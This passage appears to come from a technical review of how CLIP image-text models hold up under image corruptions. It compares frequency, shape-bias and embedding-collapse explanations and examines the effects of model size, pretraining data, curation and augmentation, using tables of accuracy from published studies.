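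The captions probably don't explain the JPEG and pixelation results. The 80 handwritten templates in Wang and colleagues' study already include "a jpeg corrupted photo of a {label}" and "a pixelated photo of a {label}", along with blurry and low-resolution versions. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) named the actual corruption in every caption, using ten synonyms for each. They tested a ViT-B/16 trained on captioned images from LAION at the highest corruption severity. Its average accuracy was 22.7% with these captions, 23.1% with "a photo of a {label}" and 24.0% with the 80 general templates.

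The four corruptions at the top of the table all disturb the arrangement of small details. Elastic stretching and glass blur move pixels within small regions, while pixelation and heavy JPEG compression replace small blocks with cruder versions. Fog and contrast mostly change broad differences in tone. This grouping only describes the results after the fact, but it is useful for checking researchers' proposed explanations.

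### Image frequencies

One family of explanations is based on the spatial frequencies in an image. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different widths. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across the image, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phases hold most of the information about where edges are, so people can usually still recognise an object after the image's amplitudes have changed.

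Researchers identify which frequencies a corruption affects by subtracting the clean images from the corrupted ones and computing the Fourier spectrum of the difference. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) averages this difference over a validation set and plots the spectrum on a logarithmic scale, because fog's small effect on high frequencies would otherwise be invisible. *FastDINOv2* (2025), which studies an encoder trained on images without captions, classes brightness, contrast, fog and frost as low-frequency corruptions and noise corruptions as high-frequency ones.

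This division does not explain CLIP's shortfalls, which average 10.3 points over the four low-frequency corruptions in the table and 10.6 points over the three kinds of noise. If CLIP relied more than standard models on one end of the spectrum, its shortfalls should be larger for corruptions at that end than for those at the other. *FastDINOv2* reports a trade-off of this sort. Its training schedule made an encoder more robust to low-frequency corruptions, which the paper attributes to greater reliance on high-frequency features.

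*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) used contrast, defocus blur and Gaussian noise to represent corruptions from low to high frequency, and measured how sensitive each model was to changes in amplitude and phase.

1. Take two random images from ImageNet's validation set and split each into amplitudes $a_0, a_1$ and phases $p_0, p_1$.
2. For an amplitude path, keep the first image's phases and replace its amplitudes with $(1-\lambda)a_0+\lambda a_1$. Moving λ from 0 to 1 in equal steps gives a sequence of 100 images.
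3. For a phase path, keep the amplitudes and mix the phases in the same way, but only for the lowest 20% of frequencies.
4. Run the model on every image in the path and record its class probabilities.
5. Calculate how abruptly the probabilities change along the path, and find the first image at which the predicted class changes.

The high frequency fraction measures how abruptly the predictions change. It applies a second Fourier transform to the 100 predictions and takes the share of their variation above a threshold frequency. "High frequency" here refers to rapid changes in the predictions, not to fine detail in the image, so a low score means that the predictions change smoothly. The team used 7,000 paths.

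They then checked how well each score predicted accuracy under a shift. The next table gives R² for each measure across 33 CLIP models.

| Test images | Clean accuracy | Amplitude score | Phase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| ObjectNet | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
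| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Both scores predict accuracy under distribution shift better than clean accuracy does, except on ImageNetV2. CLIP models with smoother predictions are more accurate on paintings, unusual photographs and corrupted images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that CLIP is robust because it is less sensitive to changes in amplitude and phase that don't change an image's meaning.

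However, the 33 models are far from independent. The team made them from only three CLIP backbones by averaging, in different proportions, the weights of a zero-shot model and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning changes many properties, and any property that shifts steadily between the two versions will correlate with robustness. Backbone size could also produce part of the correlation. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe their experiments as correlational.

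The pattern also does not hold outside the CLIP family. Across 33 other networks, including five built to resist corruptions, the amplitude score explained at most 14% of the variation on any test set. On all eight test sets, the relation between the phase score and accuracy was reversed, so networks with less smooth predictions tended to be more accurate. Smoothness along these paths is therefore not a general sign of a robust classifier.

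The results for individual corruptions fit part of the hypothesis. Lowering an image's contrast shrinks the amplitudes and leaves the phases almost unchanged, and CLIP's shortfall on contrast is small in three of the four pairs. Elastic stretching changes phases by moving edges, and CLIP's shortfall there is large. This would make sense if CLIP were less sensitive than standard models to changes in amplitude but not to changes in phase. The hypothesis covers both, so the elastic result counts against the part about phase.

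*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) claims that CLIP is oversensitive to middle and high frequencies, which looks like the opposite conclusion. Its evidence comes from adversarial attacks, which search for the small change to an image that does the most damage. An attack restricted to low frequencies had to change pixels by up to 16 levels out of 255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack that changed them by up to 2. But the paper compares CLIP with human vision, so this doesn't show that CLIP is more sensitive than a standard model. Random noise is also very different from a change designed to cause a mistake. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the CLIP ViT-B/32 trailed the standard model by 31 points under one such attack (SPSA, which sees only the model's outputs) and by 7 under Gaussian noise.

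### Shape bias and Stylized ImageNet

Another possible explanation is that CLIP relies more on the shapes of objects and less on their surface texture. Noise and blur damage texture more than outlines, so a model that relies on shape might be more robust to both.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A picture might have the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A model's shape bias is the share of its shape-or-texture answers that match the shape:

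$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape}+\text{answers matching the texture}}.$$

They compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 fine-tuned ones with 127 classifiers trained without captions. The zero-shot CLIP models had the strongest shape bias of any group, even when they used convolutional backbones, which usually favour texture. Model size did not explain this, since of two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million pairs, the small ViT-B/32 had a shape bias of 0.63 and the much larger ViT-L/14 had 0.54.

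Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced the bias to a level similar to that of other models with extra pretraining data. Tu and colleagues speculate that the bias comes from matching images with text, but did not test this. Another possible source is the sketches and cartoons in web data, which have outlines but little realistic texture.

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP scores below the standard model on Stylized ImageNet with every backbone. This is surprising for a shape-biased model, because the dataset replaces the textures in photographs but leaves their large shapes in place. Accuracies are in per cent and shortfalls in points.

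| Backbone | Standard | CLIP | CLIP's shortfall | Shortfall on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.24 | 12.71 | 7.5 | 16.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 24.25 | 17.01 | 7.2 | 15.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 30.58 | 17.19 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 36.36 | 25.76 | 10.6 | 15.8 |

Differences in clean accuracy explain part of this puzzle. In all four pairs, CLIP trails the standard model by less on stylized images than on clean ones. Measured in log-odds, CLIP's accuracy falls less than the standard model's in three pairs and by the same amount in the ViT-B/32 pair. The stylized results therefore do not show that CLIP depends more on texture.

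Shape bias also measures how strongly a model prefers shape to texture, not how well it recognises shapes. Suppose model A matches the shape on 30% of cue-conflict images, the texture on 20% and neither on the rest, for a shape bias of 0.6. Model B matches the shape on 40% and the texture on 50%, so it recognises more shapes than A but has a shape bias of only 0.44. A CLIP model could be like A, preferring shape but often failing to identify it. The tasks also differ, because cue-conflict images come from 16 broad categories such as "cat" and "car", whereas Stylized ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them hard to separate by outline alone.

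There is some evidence that shape bias helps on stylized images when other things are nearly equal. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of CLIP models, with the two models in each pair fine-tuned at different image resolutions. In every pair, the lower-resolution model had the stronger shape bias and the higher accuracy on Stylized ImageNet. With the largest backbone, a ViT-H/14, lowering the resolution from 336 to 224 pixels raised the shape bias from 0.42 to 0.51 and accuracy on Stylized ImageNet from 28% to 32%, while clean accuracy fell by about a point.

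Shape bias fits only some of the pattern across corruptions. It is consistent with CLIP's small shortfalls on noise and defocus blur, and it might also explain the trouble with elastic stretching, which bends outlines. Tu and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary photographs, where zero-shot CLIP did worse than its overall accuracy predicts on objects in unusual poses or only partly in view. Both conditions change the visible outline.

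JPEG compression is harder to fit into this account, because it leaves outlines mostly intact yet produces CLIP's largest average shortfall. Pixelation is also hard to explain this way. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes a convolutional network trained to respond similarly to an image and its blurred copy, which pushes it towards coarse, shape-like features. The network improved substantially on pixelation but became 1.9% worse on noise. CLIP's pattern is roughly the reverse, with a large shortfall on pixelation and a small one on noise. If CLIP's shape bias worked the same way as this network's, the two should have similar strengths.

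### What corruption does to CLIP's embeddings

More recent work looks inside the classifier, at the embeddings that CLIP compares with captions. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how spread out these embeddings are. Let $z_i$ be the unit-length embedding of image $i$, $\bar z_c$ the mean embedding of the $n_c$ images in class $c$, and $\bar z$ the mean over all images. With $C$ classes, the variance between classes and the variance within them are

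$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\lVert\bar z_c-\bar z\rVert^2,\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert z_i-\bar z_c\rVert^2.$$

A good classifier needs classes that are far apart compared with the spread inside each one. As a corruption became more severe, the variance between classes and the variance within classes both fell, for all 15 corruptions. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse. Corrupted images end up with similar embeddings whether or not they show the same kind of object. Across 76 conditions on CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted version of a set of tiny images in 100 classes, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the variance between classes and 0.86 with the variance within classes.

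They explain the fall with a simplified model of two classes, in which an embedding has four parts before scaling to unit length. Let m be the strength of the features that separate the classes, r the strength of irrelevant features such as the background, b the strength of a change that the corruption makes to every image alike, and n the strength of random noise. For a large number of images,

$$V_{\text{between}}\to\frac{m}{m+r+b+n},\qquad V_{\text{within}}\to\frac{r+n}{m+r+b+n}.$$

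Suppose m = 1 and r = 3. Without corruption, the variances are 0.25 and 0.75. A corruption with b = 0 and n = 4 halves the first variance to 0.125 but raises the second to 0.875. A corruption with b = 3 and n = 1 also halves the first but lowers the second to 0.5. Since Bao and colleagues saw both variances fall, corruption must push the embeddings of different images in a common direction. In effect, part of each embedding encodes the fog or noise, and less of it encodes the object.

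A smaller variance doesn't cause errors by itself. If corruption shrank every class score by the same factor, the same class would still score highest. Errors happen when the remaining differences between classes are small compared with random noise, or when the common direction brings all the images closer to the captions of a few classes. The very high correlation is therefore a sign of what goes wrong but doesn't fully explain it.

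Adachi and colleagues used a related measure, uniformity loss, which allows a direct comparison with natural shifts. It is the average of $e^{-\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert^2}$ over pairs of image embeddings. It equals 1 if all the embeddings are identical and about 0.14 if every pair is at right angles, so a higher value means less variety. They also report entropy, which measures how uncertain the predictions are. The next table gives some of their results for the LAION model, with corruptions at the highest severity.

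| Images | Accuracy (%) | Uniformity loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 67.0 | 0.513 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4 | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.9 | 0.538 | 1.22 |
| Brightness | 54.8 | 0.601 | 1.06 |
| JPEG compression | 36.8 | 0.630 | 1.63 |
| Fog | 34.4 | 0.665 | 1.68 |
| Elastic stretching | 13.4 | 0.706 | 2.30 |
| Glass blur | 11.8 | 0.735 | 2.70 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0 | 0.855 | 3.77 |

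The model is about equally accurate on ImageNet-A and on foggy images, but its embeddings are much closer together under fog. On ImageNet-R they are as varied as on clean photographs. Even a change of brightness, the mildest corruption, brings the embeddings closer together than either natural shift does. These comparisons are slightly inexact because the natural sets contain different pictures from ImageNet. Still, this difference in spread is probably the clearest available reason why success on paintings need not extend to noise. A painting of a goldfinch still has a distinctive embedding, but severe noise makes the embeddings of a goldfinch and a teapot nearly alike.

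CLIP also tends to be less accurate on corruptions that make its image embeddings less varied. Across all 15 corruptions in Adachi and colleagues' results, the correlation between uniformity loss and accuracy is about −0.90. Elastic stretching falls furthest below this trend, with accuracy about 11 points lower than a straight-line fit predicts. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) compares OpenAI ViT-B/32 embeddings of original and altered images. It finds that noise moves the embeddings the most, while elastic changes and adjustments of brightness and contrast move them very little, though the strength of these alterations may not match ImageNet-C's. Together, these results suggest that elastic stretching causes errors without making the embeddings of different images alike, perhaps by turning one recognisable shape into another.

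Variance collapse explains which corruptions lower CLIP's accuracy the most, but not where CLIP falls behind standard models. Noise causes the worst collapse, yet CLIP trails standard models by less on noisy images than on clean ones. Noise may well cause a similar collapse in standard models. Measuring the same variances in a standard ViT-B/16 would show whether it does, but both groups studied only CLIP-type models.

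Bao and colleagues also tried to reverse the collapse. Their method, Mint, adjusts a small set of scaling weights in the image encoder during testing to increase the variance between the classes CLIP predicts. It also moves each caption's vector slightly towards the average of the images assigned to that class, so not all of the improvement comes from greater variance. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at the highest severity, average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.6% to 47.0%.

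| Corruption | CLIP (%) | With Mint (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 35.1 | 48.9 | 13.8 |
| Elastic stretching | 30.3 | 43.9 | 13.6 |
| JPEG compression | 42.2 | 54.6 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 25.3 | 37.2 | 11.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.4 | 33.0 | 5.6 |
| Defocus blur | 34.6 | 39.6 | 5.0 |
| Pixelation | 53.5 | 58.2 | 4.7 |

Three of the four largest gains in this table are on elastic stretching, JPEG compression and glass blur, corruptions where CLIP does worst relative to standard models. Since a small adjustment recovers this much accuracy, a good part of CLIP's loss on these corruptions comes from how the encoder responds to the damage. The smaller gains on Gaussian noise and defocus blur may mean that these corruptions destroy more of the image, or only that this adjustment suits them less well.

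## How corruption error changes with pretraining data size and curation

CLIP models trained on more data usually make fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but a bigger training run tends to change several factors at once: the number of distinct image-text pairs, the number of samples seen, the size of the model, and curation, which is the choice of pairs to include. The number of samples seen counts repeats, so a model that passes 32 times over 400 million pairs sees 12.8 billion samples.

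All four can raise clean accuracy, and a model with higher clean accuracy normally does better on corrupted images too. An improvement in robustness itself should lower the factor by which corruption divides a model's odds of a correct answer. If that factor stays the same, corrupted accuracy has risen about as much as expected from the gain in clean accuracy, given the slope of roughly 1 estimated above.

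### Larger encoders trained on the same data

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on the same 400 million image-text pairs for the same number of passes, so comparing its ResNets mostly isolates the effect of model size. In tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on ImageNet-C rises from 26.67% for the ResNet-50 to 41.39% for the ResNet-50x16, so corruption error falls from 73.3% to 58.6%. Clean accuracy rises from 59.85% to 70.67%. The larger model also has a wider text encoder and takes larger images, so "size" here covers more than the number of weights in the image encoder.

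This gain is somewhat bigger than clean accuracy predicts. From the ResNet-50 to the ResNet-50x16, the odds of a correct answer on clean images grow by a factor of 1.6. If the odds on corrupted images had grown by the same factor, the ResNet-50x16 would score 37.0%, but it scores 4.4 points more. Corruption divides the odds by 4.1 for the ResNet-50, 3.5 for the ResNet-101, 3.7 for the ResNet-50x4 and 3.4 for the ResNet-50x16, so most of the gain in robustness comes with the first step up in size.

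Extra computation does not always help in this way. The ViT-B/16 cuts an image into patches half as wide as the ViT-B/32's, so it processes four times as many. Its accuracy is 5.0 points higher on clean images and 3.6 points higher on corrupted ones, but corruption divides its odds of being correct by 2.8, compared with 2.6 for the ViT-B/32.

The benefit of a larger encoder also depends on the corruption. From the ResNet-50 to the ResNet-50x16, accuracy rises by 22.9 points under impulse noise and by more than 21 points under both pixelation and JPEG compression. Pixelation and JPEG compression were among CLIP's worst corruptions relative to standard models, and a larger encoder seems to fix much of that weakness. Accuracy rises by only 9.4 points under elastic stretching and 8.7 under glass blur, which both move pixels around. These gains are smaller than the 10.8 points gained on clean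 images.

### One backbone trained on several datasets

We can see the effect of data by comparing models that share a backbone but differ in their training pairs. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports zero-shot results for several groups of such models. The next table lists their accuracies in per cent. The last column, calculated from these accuracies, is the factor by which corruption divides the odds of a correct classification. LAION-100M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B contain about 100 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs from Common Crawl, and CC-12M is the Conceptual Captions set.

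| Backbone | Pretraining data | Clean | ImageNet-C | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-100M | 52.5 | 27.3 | 2.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 60.2 | 35.1 | 2.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 59.6 | 35.9 | 2.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 66.6 | 41.6 | 2.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 40.2 | 3.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 64.4 | 38.2 | 2.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 70.2 | 43.0 | 3.1 |
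| ResNet-50 | CC-12M | 35.9 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 32.3 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 57.9 | 25.6 | 4.0 |

Elsewhere, the same paper reports the clean accuracies of the LAION-400M and OpenAI ViT-B/32 models the other way round. With those values, the factor would be 2.7 for both models.

More LAION data lowers corruption error, but almost all of the improvement accompanies better clean accuracy. For the ViT-B/32, error on ImageNet-C falls from 72.7% with 100 million pairs to 58.4% with 2 billion, which is an accuracy of 41.6%. This is exactly the accuracy the LAION-2B model would have if corruption divided its odds of a correct answer by the same factor as the LAION-400M model's. For the ViT-B/16, the same calculation predicts an accuracy of 43.7%, slightly above the measured 43.0%. Starting from the LAION-100M ViT-B/32 instead, the prediction for LAION-2B is 40.4%,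 or 1.2 points too low, so there may be a small extra gain at the bottom of the data range.

The ResNet-50s cover a wider range of dataset sizes, but their training data also come from different sources. Going from YFCC-15M to OpenAI's 400 million pairs raises corrupted accuracy by 15.6 points, about 1 point more than clean accuracy predicts. Starting from CC-12M, the gain is 4 points more than predicted. The YFCC-15M and CC-12M models have almost equal corrupted accuracy, even though the CC-12M model is 3.6 points better on clean images. This may be because YFCC's Flickr photographs contain more ordinary blur and grain, but two models at 10% accuracy are weak evidence for that.

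The number of distinct pairs also rises with the number of samples seen. The clean accuracies suggest that Hwang and colleagues used public LAION-2B models that had seen about 34 billion samples and LAION-400M models that had seen about 13 billion. *LAION-5B* (2022), which introduced the 2-billion-pair set, compares the two datasets on a larger backbone, ViT-L/14, with 34 billion samples seen in both cases. It reports a clean accuracy of 75.4% with LAION-2B and 73.9% with LAION-400M, so five times as many distinct pairs added 1.5 points. If the odds factor stayed constant, this gain would correspond to about 2 points on ImageNet-C, but the comparison covers only clean images.

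OpenAI's data and LAION-400M have about the same number of pairs, so comparing them is the closest available test of data source alone. At equal clean accuracy, the OpenAI models in the table are ahead by roughly 1 point on corrupted images. The advantage may be nearer 2 points, since the same OpenAI transformers scored higher in Wang and colleagues' tests, by about 4 points on clean images and 4 to 6 points on corrupted ones. The source appears to matter much more for natural shifts than for corruptions. With the ViT-B/16 backbone, the LAION-400M model is 8.1 points better on ImageNet-Sketch and the OpenAI model is 11.3 points better on ImageNet-A. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that no single source is most robust across all natural shifts.

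Hwang and colleagues did not test models trained on DataComp, DFN or MetaCLIP, three collections built with more elaborate filters, so the results above cannot show how those filters affect ImageNet-C accuracy. Two other comparisons would help a great deal, but none of the studies discussed here includes them. One would measure ImageNet-C accuracy while varying the number of distinct pairs and keeping the number of samples seen fixed. The other is the experiment suggested above, retraining after deleting the blurred and noisy images.

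### Corruptions that depend on depth

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) is the widest study of CLIP models under corruption. It covers 84 zero-shot models, trained on 3 million to 2 billion image-text pairs, on a range of tasks. For corruption, it uses 3D Common Corruptions (Kar et al., 2022) rather than ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C applies the same fog across the whole image, whereas 3D Common Corruptions uses estimated depth to make the fog denser with distance.

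Tu and colleagues used six of these corruptions, each at five severities:

- fog
- camera flash
- focus on a near part of the scene
- focus on a far part of the scene
- blur from sideways or vertical camera movement
- blur from movement towards or away from the scene

To compare architectures, the researchers used only those of the 84 models that were trained on LAION data, which kept the data source constant. They plotted each model's accuracy under a corruption against its clean accuracy and fitted one line to the convolutional networks and another to the transformers. The line for the convolutional networks was steeper for every corruption, and the difference grew with severity, especially for fog and for blur from forward movement. The researchers conclude that convolutional CLIP models resist 3D corruptions better.

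A steeper line means that a group gains more corrupted accuracy as its clean accuracy rises, but which group is more robust also depends on the height of the lines. Suppose the convolutional networks' line runs from 30% corrupted accuracy at 65% clean accuracy to 45% at 75%, and the transformers' line runs from 33% to 43% over the same range. The convolutional networks improve faster, but they have lower corrupted accuracy than the transformers at the lower end of the range.

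The result also looks inconsistent with OpenAI's models, where the transformers lose less accuracy on ImageNet-C than the ResNets. The likely reason is that "convolutional" covers very different networks. The available convolutional CLIP models trained on LAION are mostly ConvNeXts, a newer design that borrows several features from transformers. Hwang and colleagues report that a ConvNeXt trained on LAION-2B scores 70.8% on clean images and 44.5% on ImageNet-C, while a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data scores 70.2% and 43.0%. Corruption divides the odds of a correct classification by nearly the same factor for both, 3.0 for the ConvNeXt and 3.1 for the ViT, and OpenAI's ResNet-50 does far worse than either.

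Tu and colleagues found their clearest trends for data source and set size outside their corruption tests. They compared models on ordinary ImageNet photographs grouped by ten visual factors, such as an unusual pose or colour. Models trained on OpenAI's data followed a different trend from those trained on LAION. LAION models did better on unusual shapes, and OpenAI's did better on poses and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend, so training on more pairs moved a model along the trend but not above it, much as on ImageNet-C in the results above.

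### Curated and uncurated sets under 3D corruptions

Tu and colleagues also compared 12 models trained on data filtered in different ways, and these do include DFN and MetaCLIP. MetaCLIP matches captions against a list of terms and balances how often each term appears. DFN uses a network trained on high-quality data to score candidate pairs. CommonPool is drawn from Common Crawl and has a filtered version that uses a trained CLIP model to choose pairs.

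The next table gives their accuracies in per cent. "General" is an average over ImageNet's validation images and six natural-shift sets, and "3D" is the average over the six 3D corruptions at the highest severity. The last column is the general odds divided by the 3D odds. It is calculated from rounded values, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little.

| Backbone | Pretraining data | General | 3D | Ratio of odds |
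|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 61 | 32 | 3.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP-400M | 67 | 35 | 3.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 64 | 34 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 70 | 40 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool-L | 43 | 19 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool-L, filtered | 53 | 26 | 3.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 68 | 38 | 3.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP-400M | 76 | 45 | 3.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 72 | 42 | 3.6 |
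| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 78 | 50 | 3.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool-XL | 72 | 43 | 3.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool-XL, filtered | 75 | 46 | 3.5 |

Curation makes a bigger difference than size in this table. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raises accuracy under 3D corruption by 2 points for the ViT-B/16 and 4 for the ViT-L/14. Moving from LAION-2B to DFN-2B, a set of similar size, raises it by 6 and 8 points. With both backbones, MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs give slightly better accuracy under 3D corruption than LAION's 2 billion.

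LAION's creators filtered it with one of OpenAI's CLIP models, although Tu and colleagues list it as unfiltered, so the gains from DFN and MetaCLIP come from replacing one filter with another. The two CommonPool comparisons are a better test of filtering itself. At each scale, both datasets come from one pool and the models see the same number of samples, so the filtered dataset has fewer distinct image-text pairs and repeats them more often. Models trained on it still gain 7 points at the smaller scale and 3 at the larger one.

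But general accuracy rises along with 3D accuracy, and the ratio of their odds barely changes. DFN-2B raises the ViT-L/14's general accuracy from 72% to 78% and its 3D accuracy from 42% to 50%, and the ratio is about 3.5 in both cases. The filters make models more accurate overall without making them noticeably more resistant to corruption. MetaCLIP has the highest ratio with both backbones, so it gains more on the general tests than under corruption. Six of the seven general test sets contain natural shifts, so their average differs from clean accuracy, and MetaCLIP's ratio may be high because it handles those shifts better.

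These filters choose pairs mainly by how well the caption fits the image or by what the caption mentions, whereas the filter considered earlier would discard blurred or noisy pictures and so might make a model more vulnerable to blur and noise. Some of these filters may still remove damaged images indirectly, since a CLIP model is likely to give a badly blurred photograph a low score for its caption. If they do, any resulting loss of robustness was too small to cancel the general improvement.

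### Selecting data by DataComp's test suite

Gadre and colleagues introduced DataComp in 2023 as a contest in data selection. Entrants filter a pool of image-text pairs from the web, train a fixed CLIP model for a fixed number of samples and score it on 38 test sets. These include ImageNet's validation images and the natural shifts ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but not ImageNet-C. A few of the other sets have low-quality images, such as CIFAR's tiny images and photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, but none applies noise, blur or compression at controlled severities.

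This suite tests natural shifts but not corruptions, so an entrant who keeps the highest-scoring filter is selecting partly for robustness to natural shifts and not for robustness to corruptions. A filter that removed every grainy photograph could score as well as one that kept them. Because the suite omits corruptions, researchers can still use ImageNet-C as an independent test of the winning data, since the filter was not chosen for its ImageNet-C score.

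At full scale, DataComp greatly improves accuracy on natural shifts. Crabbé and colleagues report that a ViT-L/14 trained on it reaches 79% clean accuracy and averages 76% over five natural shifts, compared with 74% and 66% for LAION-2B. The 10-point gain may not carry over to corruptions, since models trained on the curated sets above gained no more under 3D corruption than expected from their general accuracy.

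DataComp also refers to datasets of different sizes. In the same results, the DataComp ViT-B/16 has 63% clean accuracy, compared with 67% for the LAION-400M version. It was probably trained at one of the competition's smaller scales, where models train on about 140 million pairs and process far fewer samples in total. Comparing it with LAION-2B as though only curation differed would make DataComp's filter look harmful.

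### Image augmentation compared with billions of pairs

Hwang and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 models whose final classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labels. These scores are not zero-shot, so they belong in a separate table, but they allow web-scale pretraining to be compared with a method of reducing corruption error that needs far fewer resources. AugReg combines image augmentation with regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. All values are in per cent except in the last column.

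| First training set | Clean | ImageNet-C | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with AugReg | 79.2 | 56.0 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | 81.8 | 58.3 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-21k, with AugReg | 84.5 | 66.5 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.3 | 62.6 | 3.5 |
| LAION-2B | 85.5 | 63.0 | 3.5 |

The ImageNet-21k model trained with the AugReg recipe scores about 1 point lower than the LAION-2B model on clean images but 3.5 points higher on corrupted ones. It was pretrained on about 14 million images, while LAION-2B is more than a hundred times larger. Hwang and colleagues attribute the higher corrupted accuracy to AugReg, which includes some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as changes in brightness and contrast. Adding AugReg to ImageNet-21k training raises corrupted accuracy by 8.2 points and clean accuracy by 2.7. Moving from OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs to LAION-2B adds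 only 0.4 points on ImageNet-C.

More pretraining data can even be a disadvantage after fine-tuning. When each of these models was fine-tuned on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the ImageNet-21k model with AugReg improved by 3.2 points on ImageNet-C, but OpenAI's model lost 16.9 points and the LAION-2B model lost 21.2. Both declined even though ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of those same validation images.

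A similar reversal occurred when the team fine-tuned zero-shot ViT-B/32 models on photographs of cars. The LAION-100M model's ImageNet-C accuracy fell from 27.3% to 20.8%, while the LAION-2B model's fell from 41.6% to 2.9%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings. With a different optimiser and a much lower learning rate, the LAION-2B ViT-B/16's average accuracy drop across all the shifted test sets shrank from 38.1 points to 4.8, so the collapse reflects poor fine-tuning choices more than an unavoidable effect of large pretraining datasets.

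### Corruptions chosen for particular uses

In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) introduced DeepBench, which tests models on corruptions suited to each use. For example, rain and motion blur affect images from a car's camera but not those from an X-ray machine. For each of six uses, they gave GPT-4o a description of the setting, asked it ten times to select from a list of possible corruptions, and kept those selected in most runs. They then applied these corruptions at several severities to images from that field and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

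The paper's mCE divides each model's error by that of a CLIP ViT-L/14 instead of the usual AlexNet, so a score below 1 means fewer errors than the ViT-L/14. Among the CLIP variants, the transformers generally did better than the ResNets, and smaller patches had no consistent effect. Higher input resolution improved robustness in all six fields, with an mCE of 0.85 to 0.97 for the version that takes 336-pixel images, although the paper's summary of its architecture results says that higher resolution reduced robustness in every field.

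The most surprising claim concerns the activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to numbers between its layers. The standard choice in this kind of transformer is GELU. QuickGELU is an approximation to it that takes less work to write in code:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x),\qquad \mathrm{QuickGELU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-1.702x}},$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two never differ by more than about 0.02. Koddenbrock and colleagues nevertheless found that a ViT-L/14 with QuickGELU was the most robust model overall, and they name QuickGELU among the features that improve robustness. The next table compares it with their baseline ViT-L/14, whose two error scores are 1 by definition.

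| Field | Clean accuracy, baseline (%) | Clean accuracy, QuickGELU (%) | mCE, QuickGELU | Relative error, QuickGELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 69 | 74 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Handheld food photos | 85 | 86 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Manufacturing | 62 | 78 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| Medical | 85 | 97 | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| People | 70 | 60 | 1.20 | 0.64 |
| Satellite | 84 | 85 | 0.84 | 1.45 |

Much of the QuickGELU model's advantage comes from clean accuracy. On medical images, its clean error is 3% and the baseline's is 15%, so it can lose more accuracy under corruption and still have a lower error. Relative error subtracts the clean error first, and by that score the QuickGELU model is worse in four of the six fields. But relative error also divides by the baseline's accuracy loss on each corruption, so the ratio becomes huge when that loss is close to zero. This probably explains why the two scores disagree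 on satellite images, where the models have almost the same clean error.

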